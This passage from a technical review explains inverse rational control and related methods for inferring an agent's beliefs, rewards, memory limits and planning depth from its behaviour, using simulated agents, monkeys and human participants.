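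No formula gives the best θ directly, so the algorithm improves θ gradually by following the gradient, the direction in which 𝒬 rises fastest. This would fail for an agent that always took the best action. A slight change in an assumed rate usually wouldn't change which action is best, so the probability of the observed action would stay the same and its gradient would be zero. At the point where another action became best, the probability would jump from 1 to 0 and its gradient would be undefined.

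The soft choice rule removes the jumps. Wu and colleagues use a temperature τ, which is 1 divided by the inverse temperature, and estimate it along with the other settings. Suppose τ is 0.2 and pressing the button is worth 0.02 more than waiting. The agent then presses with probability 0.525. If a change in θ raises the advantage to 0.04, the probability rises to 0.550, so the algorithm can detect the improvement if the agent did press.

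Fitting θ still requires knowing how each action's value changes with θ, and a change in an assumed rate also affects the value of every later action. Wu and colleagues differentiate the equation for Q(b, a) with respect to each setting, which gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. The drawback of the soft rule is that the modelled agent is slightly less than rational. It sometimes takes a worse action, and its plans allow for doing so in the future, because the equation uses an average over the next action instead of the maximum.

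### Recovering the settings of a simulated forager

In the experiment, the agent could be at either box or at a place between them. At each time step it could wait, move, or press a button to open the box it was at. Each box showed one of five colours, and a redder colour meant food was more likely. Two parameters determined how the colours depended on the food, and the colours were more informative when these parameters were further apart.

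| | True value | Value the agent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Colour parameter 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Colour parameter 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The agent gained 1 from food and 0.2 from resting in the middle, which Wu and colleagues call a grooming reward. It lost 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each step of travel, or 0.4 for the trip between boxes. Its temperature was 0.2.

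These assumptions make the agent return too early. Without the colours, it would estimate a 44 per cent chance of new food three steps after emptying box 1, when the true chance is 37 per cent. After ten steps it would estimate 65 per cent, when the true chance is 67 per cent. It also trusts the colours a little too much.

Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on 5,000 time points of this agent's behaviour. They plotted the nine estimates (four rates, two colour parameters and three rewards or costs) next to the agent's real settings and judged that they matched well. They don't quantify the errors, and the chart shows only one typical dataset, so we can't tell from this result how accurately the method recovers any particular setting.

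Wu and colleagues' description of the chart shows how the errors were related. The estimated agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often, and a higher cost of pressing the button offset this. They seem to be comparing the estimate with the simulated agent, since that agent assumed disappearance rates above the true ones. An agent that thinks food is plentiful should press often, and a higher cost makes it press less. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them.

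They also found a strong correlation between the agent's beliefs over time and those the algorithm inferred. A second simulated agent, built from the estimated settings, chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. This similarity is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because errors in them can cancel out in behaviour.

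The same approach could uncover an agent's mistakes about how the world is organised. Wu and colleagues give the example of an animal that superstitiously thinks food in one box makes food in the other more likely, when the two are independent. The observer can test for this by adding a parameter for the supposed connection.

### Continuous movement

A table of belief levels is of little use when an agent moves through open space, where positions, speeds and beliefs vary continuously. Kwon and colleagues extended the method to these cases and tested it on a task called catching fireflies. A target blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual environment and then disappears. The agent controls its forward speed and turning, and earns a reward if it stops close enough to the invisible target. Specks on the ground show how fast the agent is moving, but they vanish too soon to serve as landmarks.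 The agent has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, so its uncertainty grows as it moves.

In the model, the agent's belief is a bell curve over its position relative to the target. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method that treats motion as approximately linear over each short step, updates this belief. Kwon and colleagues report that they found no reason to doubt this approximation for the firefly task when they used more flexible particle filters.

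The policy comes from the pair of neural networks that Kwon and colleagues train once for the whole range of candidate settings. At the start of each practice episode, the program draws a new θ at random and runs the world with it. Both networks take θ and the current belief as inputs. If θ specifies weak steering, for instance, the networks learn that the agent should turn for longer. During inference, the world instead follows its real settings.

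The alternative is to train a separate policy for every candidate. Alali, Lan and colleagues did this for a simulated rescue mission in *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*. Four squares of a maze might be walls and a fifth might hold an injured person, so there were 32 possible layouts. The researchers trained one planning network and one cue-predicting network for each. This is manageable for 32 candidates, but with eight continuous parameters, even ten values of each would require 100 million policies. Sharing networks across candidates avoids training so many, but shared networks may plan better for some settings than for others, and the observer could then mistake a network's poor planning for a trait of the agent.

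Alali and colleagues also show how much the inference depends on consistent behaviour. They tried inverse temperatures from 0.001 to 100. At the lowest values, the simulated person moved almost at random, which made the true layout hard to identify. Results were best at 10 and slightly worse at 100.

Kwon and colleagues estimate θ by starting with a random guess and adjusting it to make the agent's actions more probable, averaging over simulated cues. In principle, the simulated cues should favour histories that fit what the agent did next. The published algorithm draws them from the cue noise alone, which is simpler but ignores the evidence that the agent's later actions provide about the cues.

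They tested the method on simulated agents with known settings, using 500 attempts to reach a firefly, each 5 to 15 time points long. The method closely recovered the reward function and how strongly the controls drove forward movement and turning. In a further test with 10 to 100 attempts, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as much data halved it. An animal can complete hundreds of attempts, which makes the method practical. But the test agents came from the same family as the candidates, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

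### When the observer cannot see what the agent perceives

Kwon and colleagues assume that the observer can see the agent's actions, such as the position of a joystick. Researchers in inverse optimal control often can observe neither the person's motor commands nor their perceptions, and the main difficulty is then to distinguish poor perception from dislike of effort.

A simple invented case shows why the two look alike and what can separate them. A person moves a cursor towards a target whose distance x from the centre varies from trial to trial with a variance of 1. They perceive x with random error of variance σ². They want to minimise the squared distance from the target plus c times the square of their own movement. The best movement is then, on average,

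x ÷ ((1 + σ²)(1 + c))

Someone with blurred vision (σ² = 1) who doesn't mind effort (c = 0) moves half the distance to the target on average, because they sensibly distrust what they see. Someone with perfect vision (σ² = 0) and a high cost of effort (c = 1) also moves half the distance. But when the target is in the same place each time, the first person's movements vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second person's are always the same. An observer can tell them apart by modeling this variation, but not from the averages alone.

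People's hands are also unsteady, so some of the variation has nothing to do with vision. The observer then has to use the course of the movement, including how the person corrects it as they see more. For this reason, the approximate likelihood that Straub and colleagues introduced in 2023 accounts separately for noise in perception and in movement. They applied it to partly observable versions of two classic control problems and to two tasks with human participants.

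People also move to see better, and an observer who ignored this could mistake a useful detour for clumsiness or indifference to effort. Straub and colleagues report that their method separates perceptual uncertainty from costs even when the same movements serve both to gather information and to reach the goal. They could check this against known settings for simulated agents, but they had no independent record of the human participants' costs and perceptual noise.

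### What researchers have found in monkeys and people

Inverse rational control was first applied to real behaviour in monkeys. In a conference abstract, Chen (2022), *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports a model that reproduced how they steered towards fireflies with a joystick. The fitted settings indicated that a monkey valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. They also indicated that it changed how much weight it gave to visual information when the controls responded unexpectedly. An observer who assumed that all targets were worth the same might have blamed bad navigation for the poorer performance on side targets. The abstract gives no measure of fit or comparison with other models, so it is best read as a demonstration that the method can produce a plausible account of an animal's behaviour.

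In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) fitted the model to 14 autistic people and 25 neurotypical people doing the same task. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The model had parameters for how strongly the joystick seemed to move the participant, how unpredictable that movement seemed, how noisy the participant's vision was, how uncertain the participant was about the target at first, and the penalty for moving the joystick. Most of these had separate values for forward movement and turning.

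No single parameter clearly distinguished the groups, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each person's estimates. Chen and colleagues then used a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to find the combination of parameters that best separated the groups. The person's assumption about how strongly the joystick turned them contributed most to the separation, followed by the noise and cost of turning. Chen and colleagues conclude that autistic participants perceived rotation differently and had different preferences about movement.

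Analyzing the parameters together makes sense because errors in their estimates are correlated, and a difference can be clearer in a combination of parameters than in any one of them. But a method that searches many parameters for the best dividing line between 39 people will find some separation even between arbitrary groups. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the line classifies people left out of the fit. The curved paths and faster acceleration are direct observations, but the explanation in terms of perceived rotation depends on the model.

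Eye movements offer a check that does not depend on the fitted model. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues recorded where humans and monkeys looked as they steered towards a remembered target. Their eyes followed the target's location after it disappeared, and those who tracked it better also navigated better. Human participants steered less precisely when they had to keep their eyes still. These results support the assumption that people and monkeys maintain a running estimate of where the target is. They do not confirm any particular set of inferred parameters, but a researcher could test an inferred belief by checking whether it predicts where the person looks.

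Applying such models outside the laboratory is harder. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, discuss people walking over rough ground. Walkers look about 1.5 seconds ahead, choose paths that keep at least the next five steps fairly level, and will take a longer route to avoid climbing. This trade-off depends on their leg length, so they seem to know how much effort the movement takes for their own bodies. To model where a walker looks, a researcher would need to know how uncertain the walker is about the ground and their own footing, and how the walker values effort and safety. Rothkopf and Hayhoe recommend starting with laboratory tasks that have the structure of natural ones but let the researcher control the uncertainties. They present inverse models as a promising way to estimate the remaining unknowns.

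### Comparing inferred beliefs with brain activity

If an animal has the beliefs that a model attributes to it, its brain activity should reflect them. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* describes a way to test this. The researcher first infers the animal's belief at each moment from its behaviour alone, then analyses the encoding, decoding and recoding of that belief in neural activity. Encoding is how the activity varies with the inferred belief, and decoding is how the activity leads to actions. Recoding is how the activity changes from one moment to the next, which should match how the model updates the belief when a new cue arrives. Recoding is the most demanding test, because activity might correlate with a belief without changing in the way a belief should.

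The researcher also needs an assumption about how neurons represent a belief, which Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis in the interview with Cashin-Garbutt. Neurons might represent a probability, its logarithm or a set of samples. A researcher who assumes the wrong form could miss a belief that the neurons represent.

The method passed its first test, which used an artificial neural network. In the summary of a talk on this work, Pitkow explains that the researchers trained the network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour and then found the corresponding patterns in its activity. They could inspect every unit of the network, whereas electrodes in an animal reach only a small sample of its neurons.

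In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) recorded from the brains of two monkeys in a similar task, though they did not use inverse rational control. The monkeys moved freely between two boxes 120 centimetres apart. Once a monkey collected a reward, the next one became available in that box after a random delay, averaging 10 to 30 seconds depending on the schedule, and stayed there until the monkey pressed the button. Nothing showed whether a reward was ready, but the longer a monkey waited, the more likely one was.

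The monkeys behaved as if they knew this. When a press went unrewarded after a wait of 3 to 5 seconds, their next wait was 10 per cent longer than after a rewarded press. When a press went unrewarded after a wait of more than 8 seconds, the next wait was 42 per cent longer, and they were also more likely to go to the other box.

Shahidi and colleagues recorded 1,323 single neurons or small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex over 30 sessions. They looked for patterns of activity that varied with how long the monkey had waited and with how much of its recent reward had come from the current box. The true values of these quantities were better than the neural patterns at predicting whether a press would be rewarded, but worse at predicting whether the monkey would then stay or switch. One would expect this if the patterns reflected the monkey's estimates of these quantities, because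 rewards depend on the true values while the monkey chooses based on its estimates.

Another possible explanation is that the patterns predict a switch because the monkey was already inclined to make one, since the prefrontal cortex also helps to prepare actions. Shahidi and colleagues removed activity related to walking, and found no significant difference in head, arm or eye movements before the two kinds of choice. Movement is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but an intention that the monkey has not yet acted on still could.

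A clear match between neural activity and inferred beliefs would not prove that the brain computes beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate future reward directly from incomplete observations. The network developed belief-like activity without a separate first step that computed beliefs. A brain that learned only to predict reward might do the same, and the inferred beliefs would then describe its activity well even though it did not use Bayes' rule to compute them.

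*CRCNS*, a grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a project that aimed to directly compare beliefs inferred from a monkey's steering with recordings from the same monkey. The project period ran from July 2024 to June 2026. The researchers planned to start with existing recordings from the single-firefly task, then collect new ones from a task with several fireflies, where a monkey gains more from planning ahead.

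### Agents that are not rational by any internal model

Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that researchers cannot assume agents behave rationally, "but we often do!" He calls behaviour irrational if there is no reason for it, but adds that researchers who find no reason may have missed it. If an undiscovered reason always remains possible, no evidence could refute the assumption that agents are rational. Researchers can test it only if they limit which internal models and rewards count as reasons, as Wu and colleagues did by allowing their forager nine unknown numbers and a temperature.

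The algorithm assumes that the agent solves the POMDP but does not test this assumption. In an early version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues define the task as finding the most probable settings for such an agent. Some settings will always be the most probable, even if the agent does not solve the POMDP. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent that violated the assumption.

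Suppose, for example, that the agent in the previous section's guessing game ignores the cue and guesses wherever the object was last time. Its guesses will agree with the cue about half the time, because the rounds are independent. An observer who estimates only how much the agent trusts the cues and how consistently it chooses will conclude that it thinks the cues are worthless or that it guesses at random. Either way, the observer's model gives each guess a probability of 0.5. The agent's actual rule predicts every guess, so after 20 rounds the observed guesses are about a million times more probable under that rule than under the observer's model. The observer would discover this only by comparing the model with the rule.

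Suppose the observer also allows for agents that think the object tends to stay where it is. An agent that believes this strongly and distrusts the cues would make the same guesses, so the model would fit almost perfectly. The observer could call the agent rational but mistaken. But the agent might equally be following a habit without holding any such belief, and the observer could not tell which from these guesses.

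Shahidi and colleagues found a similar problem in their foraging task. One simulated agent switched boxes after a certain number of unrewarded presses, with some random variation, and tracked neither the reward rates nor the time. Another was given the true probability of reward at both boxes and switched when the difference was large enough to justify travelling. Both divided their presses between the boxes roughly in proportion to the rewards they received, as animals commonly do. A fitted rational model that reproduced this proportion would therefore be little evidence that an animal was reasoning about rewards. The timing of individual presses is more informative, because an agent that only counts failures would not respond to how long it has waited.

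Economists have a more direct test, in which they check whether any rational explanation exists before estimating one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies it to an agent that incurs a cost for accurate information, decides how carefully to look, and then takes the best action given what it sees. The main theorem gives a set of linear inequalities, built from the agent's choices, that has a solution if and only if some combination of preferences and information costs would make those choices optimal.

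In general, conditions like these check whether the agent could have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, or by using the attention it gave to one problem on a different one. Suppose an agent wins a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and the object is on the left in only 30 per cent of the rounds when it guesses "left". It would do better to guess "right" in all those rounds, whatever it saw, so it fails the test if it cares only about points.

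But the test assumes that the agent knows how accurate its information is. An agent that thinks its cues are reliable when they are usually wrong would guess this way. It would fail the economists' test even though it acts rationally according to its internal model.

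## Inferring limits of memory and planning

Inverse rational control attributes an agent's mistakes to its internal model and its rewards. It generally assumes that the agent remembers what it has seen and can work out the best action. Computational rationality relaxes both assumptions. On this view, people do the best they can given their goals, environment and cognitive limits, so an action that looks irrational may be the best one available to someone with a poor memory or little time to think.

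Psychologists use a closely related approach called resource-rational analysis. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) attributes it to Lieder and Griffiths (2020), who proposed that mental processes balance accuracy against the time, memory and computation they use. But resource-rational analysis mainly describes how an agent with given limits should act, and does not itself provide a way to estimate those limits from human data.

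To estimate a limit, an observer needs a parameter for it and a policy for each value of that parameter. Each value needs its own policy because agents adapt to their limits. For example, someone who knows they are forgetful may check things twice, and the observer must infer the forgetfulness from the checking.

### How forgetting changes a belief

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) developed a model of this kind for memory. Earlier models covered mistaken assumptions about the world and limits on planning, but included forgetting only for particular applications, such as typing on a touchscreen.

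At each step, the agent in their model adds its latest cue and action to a store of all its earlier ones. A random process may then alter anything in the store, including old items. The parameter θ, which here stands only for the cognitive bound, controls this process. The observer never sees the altered store.

An ordinary POMDP agent can discard a cue after updating its belief, but this doesn't work if its memories can change. In the lost phone example, an unsuccessful search lowers the bedroom's probability from 0.5 to 0.17. If the person then forgets the search, they cannot undo the update from 0.17 alone, because they can't tell how much the search changed it. They have to start again from the initial probabilities and update them with the evidence they still remember.

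Zhu and colleagues therefore compute the belief from the whole remembered history each time:

b̃ₜ(sₜ) ∝ Σ P(s₀) P(õ₀ | s₀) × Πᵢ P(õᵢ | sᵢ) P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, ãᵢ₋₁)

The tildes mark the cues and actions as the agent remembers them, which may differ from the real ones. The product Πᵢ runs over steps 1 to *t*, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of earlier states. If forgetting changes one õᵢ, the agent's belief about the present also changes, even though nothing new has happened.

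In this formula, the agent treats every stored cue as correct. Its policy can still allow for forgetting, because the agent learns by practising the task with its own rate of forgetting and can pick up precautions that suit its memory. It then chooses actions by the soft choice rule, using values that depend on both its belief and θ.

### Tracking memory and belief together

The observer in this model sees the cues and the actions, and knows how the world works and what form the forgetting takes. It must infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. It has to infer them together because whether an action makes sense can depend on whether the agent remembers a cue.

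Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. The outer particles are candidate values of θ, and the inner ones are histories that an agent with that θ might remember. When the agent acts, the filter goes through these steps:

1. It adds the latest cue and action to each inner history, then applies random forgetting at the rate given by that history's θ.
2. It recomputes the belief that follows from each altered history.
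3. It finds the probability of the agent's action under that belief and the policy for that θ.
4. It multiplies the weight of each inner history by this probability, and the weight of each θ by the weighted average over its histories.
5. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

One action can be informative about both unknowns, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent looks at an object, leaves, and goes back to look again. The observer gives equal weight to two candidates, one that never forgets and one that has a 70 per cent chance of having forgotten the object by now. Suppose an agent goes back with probability 0.05 if it remembers the object and 0.8 if it has forgotten it. The action then has probability 0.05 under the first candidate and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575 under the second, so the second candidate's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.92. Among the second candidate's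 histories, those without the object now hold 97 per cent of the weight. The observer can infer that the agent is probably forgetful and has probably forgotten this object.

The computation needed for exact inference would grow faster than exponentially with time, while the computation for one filter update grows only in proportion to the length of the history. The researchers have to train a policy for every θ in advance, which is one reason they chose this filter over methods that keep proposing new values of θ.

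### Recovering forgetting rates in a maze

The test was a simulated T-maze, which researchers have long used to study working memory. The agent starts in a hallway, and a room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. The agent has to remember the object and go to whichever of the two ends at the top has the same one. It sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. Reaching the correct end earns up to 1 point, with less for slower trips, and reaching the wrong end earns nothing.

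In this experiment θ is a rate of forgetting. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being replaced by a default value. The trained agents behaved differently depending on the rate:

| Forgetting rate | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down to see the object, then goes straight to the correct end |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object repeatedly before leaving |
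| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets the object before the turn, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Does not look at the object at all, and picks an end at random |

Repeated looking helps because the agent may forget one sighting and remember another. If it forgets each sighting with probability 0.4 per step, a sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 0.22. If the agent waits for three sightings in a row and needs the information three steps after the last one, the chance that it still remembers at least one is 0.37. It also makes sense for an agent with no memory not to look, since looking would take time and the agent would still have to guess. Someone who saw only these two agents might call the first hesitant and the second careless, although both are doing what works best for them.

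Zhu and colleagues tested the inference on simulated agents with rates from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, using five random seeds. The observer started with equal probabilities for all the rates and watched for 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze. In their example, the true rate was 0.4. The first action changed the probabilities a lot, and then the posterior hovered between 0.4 and 0.6, because agents with those two rates often act alike. Further actions gradually settled it on 0.4.

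Averaged over all the rates, the distance between the posterior mean and the true rate ended at 0.0087 (standard error 0.0035). Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips. By step 45 the error was 90 per cent lower than after the first step, and by step 78 it was 95 per cent lower.

An error of 0.0087 is much smaller than the gap of 0.1 between neighbouring candidate rates. This is possible because the true rate was always one of the candidates, so the posterior could put nearly all its weight on it. For a person whose rate was 0.45, the posterior could at best give similar weight to the two nearest candidates. The result is good evidence that the filter can pick the right rate from a list, but weaker evidence of how precisely it would estimate a rate that is not on the list.

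The extended version, *More Than Irrational* (2025), also varies τ in the soft choice rule. The filter worked well with τ at 1, 3 and 5, and with τ falling from 5 to 1 during the run. With τ at 10, the filter was slower and ended with a larger error. The appendix attributes this to the agent's actions being more random at high τ, but in the formula for the policy, a higher τ makes the agent more consistent. It is therefore unclear whether raising τ made the actions more or less random in the experiment.

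### Choosing what help to give

An observer that knows why someone is making mistakes can choose help that suits the cause. Zhu and colleagues built an assistant for the same maze that could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest the next move. Reminders carried a small penalty and suggestions a larger one. The assistant knew where the goal was but had to infer the user's forgetting rate and current memory from their actions, so its own task was a POMDP in which these were the hidden part of the state.

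The assistant used the nested particle filter to maintain its beliefs about the user, and reinforcement learning to learn when to offer each type of help. Fixed rules determined the content of the help. A suggestion gave the best move for someone who knew the full state of the maze, and a reminder repeated one of the important cues the user had received earlier.

The assistant learned to intervene rarely with users whose forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. It gave many more reminders and suggestions when the rate was between 0.4 and 0.8. In the examples with rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the reminders came near the end of a trip, just before the user had to choose a side. At 0.9 and above, the assistant relied more on suggestions because these users would soon forget any reminder. It gave a user with no memory one suggestion per trip, at the last step.

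These results depend on how the simulated users respond to help. The users always believe a reminder, and they follow a suggestion only when they are uncertain enough about what to do. Real people might ignore reminders or find them annoying. The published results describe which help the assistant gave, but do not compare the users' success with what they would have achieved under a simpler rule, such as a reminder before every turn.

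The study used only simulated users, and it assumed that the observer knew the layout of the maze and the exact form of the forgetting. Zhu and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, and say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. People may misremember something instead of forgetting it, or forget it and remember it later. An observer who allowed only for permanent forgetting would still have to describe these people with some rate of forgetting. The applications section covers evidence from real users of such assistants.

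### Inferring how much an agent plans

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a limit on planning. They start from a weakness of the soft choice rule, which makes the probability of an action depend on how good the action is but not on how hard it is to discover that. In their example, an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is no longer than before but takes more searching to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The soft choice rule gives the same probabilities in both mazes, so an observer who relied on it might decide that the agent's preferences had changed.

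Jacob and colleagues instead suppose that the agent plans by some step-by-step procedure and stops after *k* steps, where *k* is its budget. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the observer estimates a distribution η over budgets for each agent or group:

P(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | η) × P(a | s, R, k)

R stands for the rewards, which the observer can estimate at the same time. Jacob and colleagues compute the sum without planning again for every possible budget. They use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point with a usable one. A 20-step search produces the result of every shorter search along the way, so one run provides the probabilities for every budget up to 20 steps.

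They first tested this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a rough formula to judge the positions they reached. The method recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new positions. A model that inferred an inverse temperature instead predicted 20 per cent, and its temperature estimates did not differ noticeably between the agents that searched 1 move ahead and those that searched 20. The test conditions were ideal for the method because the agents planned exactly as it assumed.

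The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game that pairs of people had played. The speaker saw three colours and described one so that the listener could pick it out. A literal speaker names the colour. A speaker who reasons further considers how the listener would interpret the name, and might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning.

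Adding budgets hardly improved the predictions. A purely literal model identified the target colour from the speaker's words 83.3 per cent of the time. Separate budgets for six levels of skill raised this to 84.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for separate inverse temperatures, while separate budgets for three levels of difficulty lowered it to 82.7 per cent. The estimated budgets indicated extra reasoning only in the hardest rounds. They also indicated that the weakest pairs used only literal speech, while the stronger pairs were a mixture.

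The third test was chess, where the budget is the number of positions a player considers in a tree search, a method chess programs use to explore possible moves and replies. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human moves to judge positions, then estimated budgets from a smaller set of about 75,000 moves. With a separate budget for each level of player, the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves. An existing method that adjusts how the search explores predicted 43.77 per cent, and a network that imitated people without searching, 42.06 per cent.

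The estimated budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The model had no information about which groups should plan more, so these trends support the budget estimates better than the small gain in accuracy does. The link with time is the most convincing, because extra time directly allows more thought. The link with rating could have another explanation, because the model used the same network to evaluate positions for every player. If strong players see at a glance that a position is bad, the model can only account for their better moves by giving them a larger budget.

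### When updating a belief is costly

In both of these models the agent has a limit it cannot change. Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025), in *Frugal inference for control*, consider an agent that could form the best possible belief but has to pay for it. For a single quantity *s* that the agent tries to keep near zero, it minimises the expected sum over time of

C_s s² + C_a a² + C_n I(s; b)

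The first term is the penalty for being off target, and the second is the effort of movement. I(s; b) is the mutual information between the state and the belief, which measures in bits how much information the belief contains about the state. C_n is the penalty per bit.

A simplified one-off guess shows why such an agent might leave some uncertainty in place. Suppose the agent is penalised by its squared error, the quantity has a variance of 1, and the cues could reduce this to 0.1. If the distributions are normal, the first bit of information reduces the variance to 0.25 and the second would reduce it only to 0.06, so each further bit helps less. If each bit used adds a penalty of 0.1, the agent does best to use all the information in the cues. If each bit adds 0.3, it does best to stop at a variance of about 0.22. The agent starts to leave information unused when the penalty per bit exceeds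 about 0.14.

Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found a similar switch in the full problem, where the agent acts repeatedly and its actions affect what happens next. When information carries a low penalty or errors carry a high one, the agent fully updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it leaves some uncertainty unresolved and compensates with stronger movements, which the researchers call "thinking less, moving more". An observer who noticed only the extra movement could easily conclude that the agent does not mind effort.

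Once the agent stops using all the information, there is no longer a single best strategy. Some of the equally good strategies give little weight to new cues and correct errors gradually, while others give new cues too much weight and keep reversing direction to fix the resulting mistakes. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, two strategies had the same overall costs but produced very different movements. A hovering drone with two propellers had infinitely many equally good strategies.

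Each of these strategies also looks like perfect inference by an agent with a mistaken model of the world. For example, an agent that gives cues too much weight acts as if the world were noisier than it is. Inverse rational control would attribute this mistaken belief to the agent, even though the simulated agents knew exactly how the world worked and were only saving computation. Raising the stakes could help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that is saving computation should start to use more of the evidence, while an agent with a fixed wrong model has no such reason to change how it reads the cues.

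Olivos-Castillo and colleagues worked out how an agent should act if it is penalized for using information. They did not try to infer the size of this penalty from behaviour, and they used no human or animal data. They derived the strategies for linear motion and normally distributed noise. When they ran them on the more realistic nonlinear drone, the strategies with gradual corrections performed poorly.

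### Telling a limit from random error

A low inverse temperature can already account for most mistakes, so a cognitive limit is worth adding to the model only if it helps predict when the mistakes happen or what the agent does to avoid them.

| Source of mistakes | When mistakes should be more common | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | When the options are close in value | No particular precautions |
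| Forgetting | When more time has passed since the agent saw the cue | Longer looks and return visits |
| Limited planning | When the best option takes more search to find | Good choices on short problems |
| Costly inference | When errors matter little or information is expensive | More movement to correct errors |

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that separates some of these effects. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then says which one is different. Only the final answer counts, so the researchers can measure how well people gather evidence separately from how well they use it.

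In this model, a forgetful player's evidence from each round fades at a constant rate, while a stubborn player gives early evidence more weight than later evidence. Another parameter sets how consistently the player's final answer follows the remembered evidence. Because the fading is gradual and not random, the observer can compute what the player remembers directly from what the player saw, without a particle filter.

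Guiomar and colleagues started with the model fitted to an ideal player and changed one parameter at a time. Making the final answer less consistent reduced success by up to 39 percentage points through poor use of the evidence, but did not affect how well the player gathered it. Poor memory reduced success by 17 to 21 points through poor use of the evidence and by another 3 to 4 through poor gathering, because a player who misremembers earlier results also picks worse buttons to try next. With a stubborn memory, the final answers soon stop improving as the game goes on, while with a forgetful one, most of the improvement comes late.

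### Limits estimated from human behaviour

Forty-six people played 100 games each of the button task. They answered correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for an ideal player. Guiomar and colleagues attribute 1.5 percentage points of the gap to people's choice of buttons and 5.8 to their use of the evidence. The fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a simple count of how often each option was chosen, and the researchers could recover known parameters from simulated games. The memory parameter was hard to estimate for players who answered almost at random, because their answers hardly depended on what they remembered.

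The human fit pools the 46 people into one player. If some were forgetful and others stubborn, these tendencies could partly cancel out and make the pooled player appear to have a good memory. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) estimates limits for individual participants, with separate parameters for memory and computation. The researchers simulated a wider range of limits than the estimates covered, to check that their predictions did not depend on one particular choice.

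*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) compared planning in 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 adults aged 65 to 75. Participants steered a spaceship between planets that added or removed fuel, with three moves in each round. They could move to the next planet with certainty or jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target 90 per cent of the time in some rounds and 50 per cent in others. When it missed, the spaceship landed next to the target.

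The model adds up the probability of each choice across planning depths of one, two and three moves, much as Jacob and colleagues add up over budgets. It also has an inverse temperature, so shallow planning and random error can vary separately. Younger adults planned an average of 2.21 moves ahead when jumps were reliable and 2.16 when they were not, compared with 1.55 and 1.52 for older adults. Older adults were also less consistent, with an inverse temperature of 1.43 compared with 1.92 for younger adults. Both age differences were statistically significant, so a model with only one of the two parameters would have merged two effects.

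In the best models, people also ignore the less likely results of a jump. This shortcut reduces the number of possible sequences from 64 to 8. In simulations, it did not lower the score when jumps were reliable, and it still achieved 89 per cent of the best possible score when they were not.

Two problems make the age difference in planning less certain. First, someone who cares less about later rewards acts much like someone who does not look as far ahead, and Sass and colleagues found that they could not estimate both at once. They assumed that everyone valued later fuel as much as immediate fuel, so any impatience would be mistaken for shallow planning. Second, the model fitted older adults less well. Sass and colleagues suggest that older adults may have chosen more randomly or used a strategy that the researchers did not consider.

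Estimates of planning depth also vary a lot between tasks. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that a model looking one move ahead fits people's play in unfamiliar games slightly better than one looking three moves ahead, though the difference mostly disappears towards the end of a game. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by van Opheusden and others that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in another board game, counting both players' moves, and that experts look further. The games and models differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that a person plans to the same depth in every task.

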